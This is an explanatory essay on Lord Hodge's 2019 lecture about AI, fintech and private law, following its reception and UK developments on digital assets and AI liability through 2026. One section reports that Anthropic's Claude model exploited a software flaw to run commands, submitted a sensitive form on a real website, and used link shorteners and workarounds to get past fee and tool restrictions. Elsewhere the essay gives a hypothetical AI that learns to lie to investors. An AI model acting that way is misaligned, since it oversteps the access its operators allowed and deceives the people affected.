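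Hodge also suggested using a sandbox to test laws. Lawyers could work out how a draft rule on contract, tort or property would apply to each transaction in a trial. If two programs had agreed on an absurd price, for example, the lawyers could check whether a proposed rule on mistake gave a sensible result. This would give Parliament evidence that a court does not normally have. But a trial with one firm would not reveal much about herding, and customers who know that the firm will cover their losses have little reason to bring the disputes that would test a rule properly.

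The lecture's other main proposal was for international rules. Hodge pointed out that the US, the EU and the UK already treated cryptoassets in conflicting ways. The rules could take the form of a model law, which each country can enact for itself, like those the UN Commission on International Trade Law produces, or a convention, which binds the states that ratify it. At the very least, he wanted countries to agree on which country's law governs contracts and property on a ledger that crosses borders. He thought that UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation that works to harmonise private law, might have a role, partly because developing countries might otherwise suspect the large economies of dictating the rules. Failing that, the leading trading nations could build a consensus among themselves.

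Regulators had already begun to cooperate. In August 2018 the FCA and eleven others announced the Global Financial Innovation Network, which would let firms test a product in several countries at once. Hodge hoped that common standards would discourage firms from basing themselves wherever the rules were weakest. But regulators cannot settle who owns a token, so countries would still need to agree on private law even if joint testing succeeded.

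### The press coverage

The legal press was more interested in the idea of giving computers legal personality. The Solicitors Journal headline, *Supreme Court recommends endowing robots with 'legal personality'*, contained at least two mistakes. Hodge was speaking for himself, not the Court, and he had recommended only that lawyers explore the idea. He had also talked about computers, not robots. The short article underneath was more careful and said that he thought the idea "possible".

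Legal Futures' *Let robots own property, Supreme Court justice suggests* had a similar headline, but its text kept "one option" and reported Hodge's view that new legislation would be needed. McKinney's *Computers could own property, Supreme Court judge says*, on the website Legal Cheek, called the idea "whacky" but quoted Hodge's cautious sentence in full. Scottish Legal News' *Lord Hodge suggests computers could be given legal personality* left out "one option". It quoted his questions about negligence and fraud at length, but not his argument that Parliament would have to answer them.

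The Law Society of Scotland's *Fintech will require imaginative legal solutions* gave the fullest account of the argument. It opened with the need for legislation and "innovative regulation", and quoted the passage on institutional competence in full. It also covered sandboxes and model laws, and listed legal personality last among the legal issues, as another option to explore. The Herald, writing for business readers in Scotland, did not mention legal personality. It summarised the problems with contract, liability and property well, but not Hodge's reasons for thinking that judges could not solve them, and it got the lecture's title wrong.

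### Dunkley's reply

Dunkley made the most detailed criticism. He thought Hodge had been misled by a common belief that AI makes decisions independently of people. He argued that designers choose the training data, the variables the system considers and the limits it works within. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a Google program that learned Go by playing against itself. People still had to give it the rules, so illegal moves were never among its options and it could not cheat. If a rogue programmer had made illegal moves available and the program had learned to cheat, the programmer would, in his view, have been responsible.

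Dunkley applied the same reasoning to most of Hodge's questions. He argued that an AI system would breach a contract only if its designers had taught it that breach was sometimes acceptable, so the designers could answer for it. The intention to make a contract would come from the people who designed, bought or operated the system. Courts could require reasonable care from those people, as they do from the designers of ordinary machines. He pointed out that a passenger who buys a railway ticket from a machine has a contract with the railway company.

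He also thought legal personality was unnecessary. If a bank needed a separate legal person, it could set up a shell company to own the code, as *Salomon* already allows. The company could own copyrights, take out insurance and be a defendant in court, which covers nearly everything on Hodge's list. It could leave the same shortfall in the £50 million case, because it too might have only £1.2 million of insurance, but it would not require a new kind of legal person.

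Dunkley's last criticism was that judges were "optimistic" if they expected legislation before the cases reached them, because technology was moving faster than regulation and Brexit was occupying Parliament. He thought they would therefore have to develop the "institutional capacity" to decide those cases. He quoted the phrase as Hodge's, but Hodge had said "competence". Judges can increase their capacity by learning about technology, as Dunkley urged, but Hodge meant that a court is the wrong body to hold consultations and design an insurance system, however much its judges know. Dunkley had a stronger argument that courts cannot turn a case away because Parliament has not acted.

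In an interview for *Common law and artificial life* (Nicholson, 2019), Iain Mitchell QC, who chaired the Scottish Society for Computers & Law, also said that a human being or a company would always have to take responsibility, or "carry the can". He thought that inventing a new kind of person might be "taking a sledgehammer to crack a nut". He was fairly confident that the common law could cope with self-driving cars, given "a little help from the legislature".

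Mitchell was less sure than Dunkley about how far back to trace responsibility. Much software includes open-source code written by volunteers, and he gave the example of a teenager abroad who contributes a few lines without knowing that they will end up in an AI system. It would be hard to justify holding that teenager strictly liable or requiring them to buy insurance. This is a reason to prefer a rule that makes only the firm operating the system liable to one that covers everyone who helped to build it.

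### Does an AI system have to be taught to break rules?

Later AI systems have provided a test of Dunkley's claim about breach. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended behaviour by its model Claude. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It had also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. As an example of the form-filling, IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched a description.

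Anthropic said the effects were minimal, and none of these actions was necessarily a breach of contract, although getting around a fee comes close. The actions still count heavily against Dunkley's claim. AlphaGo Zero could choose only from a fixed list of legal moves, whereas a model with internet access has no such list. Link shorteners are ordinary tools, and a designer can let a model use the web without teaching it that a shortened link is a way past a restriction. Dunkley could rightly reply that people still chose the training data and gave the model its access, but that makes them responsible for taking a risk, not for teaching the model to misbehave.

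His broader point about tracing responsibility still holds. The model was clearly Anthropic's, since the company briefed the White House and notified each of the agencies involved. According to IANS, it also restricted some kinds of internet access during testing. If one of the agencies had lost money, it would have known whom to sue, but it might not have won. Under the standard of reasonable care that Dunkley favoured, it would have had to show that Anthropic should have foreseen the behaviour and done more to prevent it. That will be easier to show in later cases, because a company that has published a report about a behaviour will struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

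Sales had already raised a similar doubt about contracts. He discussed an earlier stage of the Singapore case that the Law Commission later relied on. In that case, a fault had led two trading programs to make deals at about 1/250th of the currency's true value. The judge looked at what the programmers had in mind, which is close to Dunkley's method. Sales thought that as programs became more independent, this approach might come to seem "completely unreal".

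### Citations by judges and scholars

Sales made the most substantial later use of the lecture. He cited it three times, on the use of fintech to assess credit and insurance risks, on the limits of the common law, and on registration and insurance for machines. Like Hodge, Sales thought that the main response had to come from legislation and international cooperation. He also wanted a new public commission of experts that could examine important algorithms in confidence and report on them. This would give courts and Parliament some of the technical knowledge that Hodge thought judges lacked. Sales published a revised version of his own lecture in the journal *Judicial Review* in 2020, and the journal *Judicature* carried it as *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), so Hodge's suggestions may have reached some readers that way.

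Academic lawyers said little about the lecture. Chesterman's discussion of company-style personality for AI addresses many of the same issues and cites both *Bumper* and Turner's book, but not Hodge. A 2020 book chapter under Hodge's name appears to reprint the Shanghai lecture, so scholars who cite it are not citing the Edinburgh one.

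## What courts, legislators and Lord Hodge did next, 2019 to 2026

### Hodge's later speeches

Hodge kept speaking about technology while he was a judge, and each time he reused much of the Edinburgh text. But he became more cautious about legal personality for computers and about how much judges can do.

After the lecture, Lord Hodge stopped arguing for legal personality for AI systems, though he never withdrew the idea. Three weeks later, on 4 April 2019, he gave *Law and technological change* (2019) to the British Irish Commercial Bar Association in Edinburgh. He no longer invited lawyers to explore legal personality, and only asked whether an AI system should have it. He also asked who should be liable if the law required the system to have insurance and it had none. In *Technology and the Law* (2020), a lecture in London on 10 March 2020, he called personality "one possibility", which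 lawmakers could combine with other liability rules or reject in favour of them. *The Law and AI* (2023), a lecture at De Montfort University in Leicester on 30 November 2023, repeated this and also discussed ChatGPT. He left the bishop, Salomon and the ruined temple out of all three speeches.

His explanation of why judges could not do the work changed too. In the Edinburgh lecture he said they lacked "institutional competence". In April 2019 he changed this to "constitutional competence", which suggests that judges would be overstepping their role. In 2020 he added that they lacked the resources, but he also softened "not practicable" to "probably not practicable". By 2023 he had dropped the word "competence" and said that judges did not have "the resources or the opportunity" when they heard individual cases. This is a weaker objection, because a run of suitable cases could give judges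 the opportunity, whereas a lack of authority would mean leaving the rule to Parliament. Hodge did not say he had changed his mind, and he still thought that a court could not make policy or consult the public.

### Quoine v B2C2

In his 2020 London lecture, Hodge also explained a real dispute, *B2C2 v Quoine*, at length. The Singapore International Commercial Court gave its first judgment in the case on 14 March 2019, the day of the Edinburgh lecture, so he could not have used it there. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled about two weeks before the London lecture.

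Quoine ran a digital currency exchange and also traded on it. Another trader, B2C2, used a program that worked out prices from the orders on the exchange. If there were none to work from, the program used a fixed fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether. In 2017 Quoine forgot to make some necessary changes to its systems, and its own trading program stopped producing orders. B2C2's program switched to the fallback price, and B2C2 sold Ether in 13 trades at that price when the market rate was 0.04 Bitcoin. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

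Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake, so the contracts did not bind them. The judges rejected this argument under the common law, because the programs had followed their instructions and there was no mistake about the terms. Equity, a more flexible set of rules, can still release people from a contract if the other side knew of their mistake and exploited it. A program that follows fixed rules cannot know of a mistake, so the judges agreed to look at what B2C2's programmer knew.

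The judges disagreed about how to do so. The majority asked whether the programmer, when he set the fallback price, knew that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he meant to profit from that. They decided that he did not, since he would have had to "foresee a perfect storm of events", and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract. Lord Mance, a retired UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked whether an honest and reasonable trader who learned what had happened would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. He thought such a trader would have, because the price was 250 times the market price.

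Both programs followed fixed rules, so the case did not settle how the law treats programs that learn. Mance's approach would suit a learning program better than the majority's, since a judge can recognise an absurd price without knowing how the program arrived at it. But Hodge doubted that equity could develop far enough to cover autonomous trading. He said that legislation would "probably be needed", but did not explain why Mance's test would fail.

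The test deals only with obvious blunders. If two learning programs make a deal on terms that are unusual but not absurd, a court must still decide whether their owners agreed to those terms. Such deals have become more likely since 2020. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) discusses AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In one example, a traveller's agent negotiates the price of a room with a hotel's agent and then books it. In another, the agents of two competitors fix prices without either company knowing.

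The law firm Freshfields reports in *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) that policymakers are increasingly concerned with how existing regulation will work as firms let AI make decisions and act on them. It cites the FCA's Mills Review and a Treasury plan for AI in financial services. Regulators can require a bank to supervise its AI agent, but private law determines whether two agents have made a binding contract.

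### Digital assets in England

English judges dealt with digital assets much sooner than Hodge's lecture implied they could. In November 2019 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers chaired by Vos, published a legal statement on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The taskforce concluded that a cryptoasset could be property even though it was neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action.

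The statement had no legal force, but a High Court judge adopted its reasoning within a month, in *AA v Persons Unknown*. Hackers had locked the computers of a Canadian insurance company, and the company's insurer in England had paid them a ransom in Bitcoin. Investigators traced most of the coins to an exchange. Mr Justice Bryan held that the coins were property and granted an injunction to stop anyone from moving them. The hackers did not appear in court to argue otherwise, so the reasoning was barely tested. But in *D'Aloia v Persons Unknown* (2024), another High Court judge held after a full trial that a different cryptoasset was also property.

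The Taskforce had also addressed one of Hodge's objections, that a court cannot hold a public consultation. It held one before it wrote the statement, and judges could then use the result. Hodge called the statement "authoritative" in 2020.

In June 2023 the Law Commission reported that the common law was flexible enough to accommodate digital assets. It still recommended a statute to confirm that these assets could form a distinct category of property, as Hodge noted that November. The Commission wanted judges to continue developing the details, with guidance from a panel of experts. Parliament passed the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which became law on 2 December that year and applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

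The Act's only substantive rule is that a thing can be the object of personal property rights even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. This removes the obstacle that troubled the Court of Appeal in the 2014 database case. But the Act does not define a digital asset or explain how a buyer becomes its owner, so judges will have to work that out. On this subject, events followed Vos's plan more closely than Hodge's, and Dunkley was right that the courts would have to act before Parliament did.

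### Digital assets in Scotland

Hodge's argument for legislation worked better in Scotland. In his April 2019 speech he suggested that Scottish law reformers ask the same questions about digital currencies as people in London were asking. By March 2020 he was leading a Scottish Government working group on the subject with the Lord Advocate, the government's senior legal adviser. By November 2023 an expert group he chaired had recommended legislation.

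He told members of the Scottish Parliament that Scottish courts had too few cases to settle the matter. This argument is more practical than the one about competence, and better. London's courts regularly hear disputes about stolen cryptoassets. In Scotland, lenders and investors might have had to wait years for someone else to bring a case, and an English ruling would not have settled Scots law.

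The Scottish Parliament passed the *Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026* on 5 March 2026, a few months after Hodge retired, and it received royal assent on 16 April. Ministers had to choose when the property rules would take effect, and did so in the *Digital Assets (Scotland) Act 2026 (Commencement) Regulations 2026*, published on 4 June. The whole Act now appears to be in force.

Under the Act, a digital asset must arise from an electronic system that makes it "rivalrous", and it must exist independently of the legal system. A system makes a thing rivalrous if it keeps an unchangeable record of transactions and uses that record to stop people from spending or transferring the same thing twice. A Bitcoin qualifies, but a digital photograph normally does not, because people who send a copy still have the original. Money in a bank account does not qualify because it is a debt the bank owes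 the customer, and the debt would not exist without the law.

The Act classifies digital assets as incorporeal moveables, which is close to the "new form of intangible moveable property" that Hodge had called for in his 2020 London lecture. But for acquiring ownership, it treats them like physical objects, with control in place of possession. A person has control if they can start a transfer, and the law presumes that whoever has control is the owner.

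The Act also settles whether an innocent buyer can keep a stolen token, a question Hodge had left open in Edinburgh. Suppose a thief sells a stolen Bitcoin to Isla, who does not know it was stolen. Isla becomes the owner, and the victim has to pursue the thief. If the thief had sold her a stolen bicycle, she would normally have had to give it back. The rule makes tokens easier to trade, because buyers do not have to investigate every previous owner, but it leaves victims of theft worse off. Hodge thought a legislature should make this kind of policy decision, which here means choosing between two innocent people.

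David Fox, a law professor at Edinburgh, called the Act "a foundational legislative building block" in Scottish Legal News' *New act gives digital assets legal status in Scots law*. An article for the Edinburgh Chamber of Commerce, *The Digital Assets (Scotland) Bill*, listed what further reforms would have to cover, including the jurisdiction of Scottish courts, the enforcement of claims, the regulation of firms that hold assets for others, and insolvency. The last two matter a great deal to customers of exchanges, because an exchange often controls its customers' Bitcoins and is therefore presumed under the Act to own them. If the exchange fails, the customers may have to prove that it did not own them.

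### Liability and legal personality

In *Thaler v Comptroller-General* (2023), the UK Supreme Court, with Hodge on the panel, held that only a human can be an inventor under the Patents Act 1977, and so refused Stephen Thaler patents for inventions he attributed to his AI system. The judges were interpreting the Act and did not decide whether the law should protect inventions made by machines.

The Law Commission returned to legal personality in its 2025 discussion paper but proposed no reforms. It cited Turner's book, the temple case and Sales's 2019 lecture, but not Hodge. It saw three possible advantages in making AI systems legal persons. A system could be held liable when no human or company was. Developers might innovate more if they were not liable themselves. The systems might also learn to behave more safely if they could be liable. But companies could use AI systems as liability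 shields, and letting a system hold enough money to pay its victims would be complicated.

The Commission doubted that any current system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality. It mentioned autonomy, awareness and intention as tests that scholars had suggested. This doubt has little bearing on Hodge's proposal, because he modelled it on the company, which needs no intelligence to be a legal person. The risk of liability shields is a much bigger problem for the proposal. The Commission also pointed out that a system with legal personality would still need a standard of care, and was unsure whether a human professional would be the right comparison.

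Its examples make some of Hodge's questions about fault more precise. In one, a household robot passes every safety test and then injures a baby while cleaning. The makers could not easily claim the harm was unforeseeable, since even a very unlikely accident can be foreseeable in law. But they might escape liability because they had taken reasonable care. In another, a company lets an AI system write to investors without checking its messages, and the system learns that lies sell more investments. It is a crime to make such statements knowingly or recklessly, but prosecutors might fail to prove either, because nobody at the company knew about the lies and the risk might have seemed small.

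On 7 July 2026 the Taskforce published a statement on AI and liability, covering harm that nobody caused deliberately, as Lavy, Munden and colleagues explain in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. Turner was one of the statement's six authors, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). He had argued in his book that AI needed rules of its own, but the statement concluded that existing law could deal with most cases. The two positions are compatible because he was proposing what the law should be, while the statement described current law.

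Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) sets out the main conclusions. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be liable. A company also cannot be vicariously liable for an AI system in the way an employer is for its staff, so one of Sales's suggestions would not work unless Parliament changed the law. But some organisations owe duties they cannot delegate. A hospital, for example, must treat its patients safely, and would probably be liable if its AI harmed one, even if it had used the system carefully. If several firms had each carelessly contributed to the same damage, a victim might not have to prove that any one firm's carelessness was enough to cause it.

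Matthew Lavy, who chaired the drafting committee, said in Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) that remedies for AI harms did not require "a new liability regime". Hodge had said almost the opposite about fintech. Vos, however, acknowledged that few cases had yet reached the courts. Dunkley had expected judges to face these disputes before Parliament was ready, but they had had little to decide on liability.

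The Taskforce's conclusions are less reassuring for finance than for medicine, because a hospital owes a duty to its patients while a bank generally owes none to strangers who trade in the same market as its program. English courts seldom award damages in negligence for purely financial loss unless the defendant had accepted some responsibility towards the claimant. The investors who lost £50 million in the earlier example might therefore recover nothing from the bank, even if they proved it had been careless.

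Others wanted the law to change. In March 2026 Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, welcomed the Taskforce's work but said it had to become easier to prove what had caused an AI harm and who should pay, as CMS reported in *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026). In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calling the law "patchy and confused" and urging the government to act immediately. It objected that developers were too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. The Taskforce, by contrast, had concluded that developers of general-purpose models would not usually be liable for uses they could not foresee.

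In October 2026 the Law Commission, in its *Product liability* project, proposed legislation that would shift some of the burden back to producers. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, but the Commission had said in 2025 that it probably did not cover software. The legislation would extend the Act to AI systems, including those that customers download. If a defect were exceptionally hard to prove, a court could presume that there was one unless the producer showed otherwise. Hodge had described a similar EU proposal in 2023, for a presumption about causation, but the EU later abandoned the directive that contained it.

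A judge could hardly make these changes while applying the 1987 Act, so they support Hodge's view of what legislation is for. But they would do little for the victims he had in mind in Edinburgh. The Act lets consumers claim for injuries and some damage to property, and the Commission wants to add lost data and set out new rules on psychiatric harm. None of its main proposals would cover investors who lose money because a trading program malfunctions. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027.
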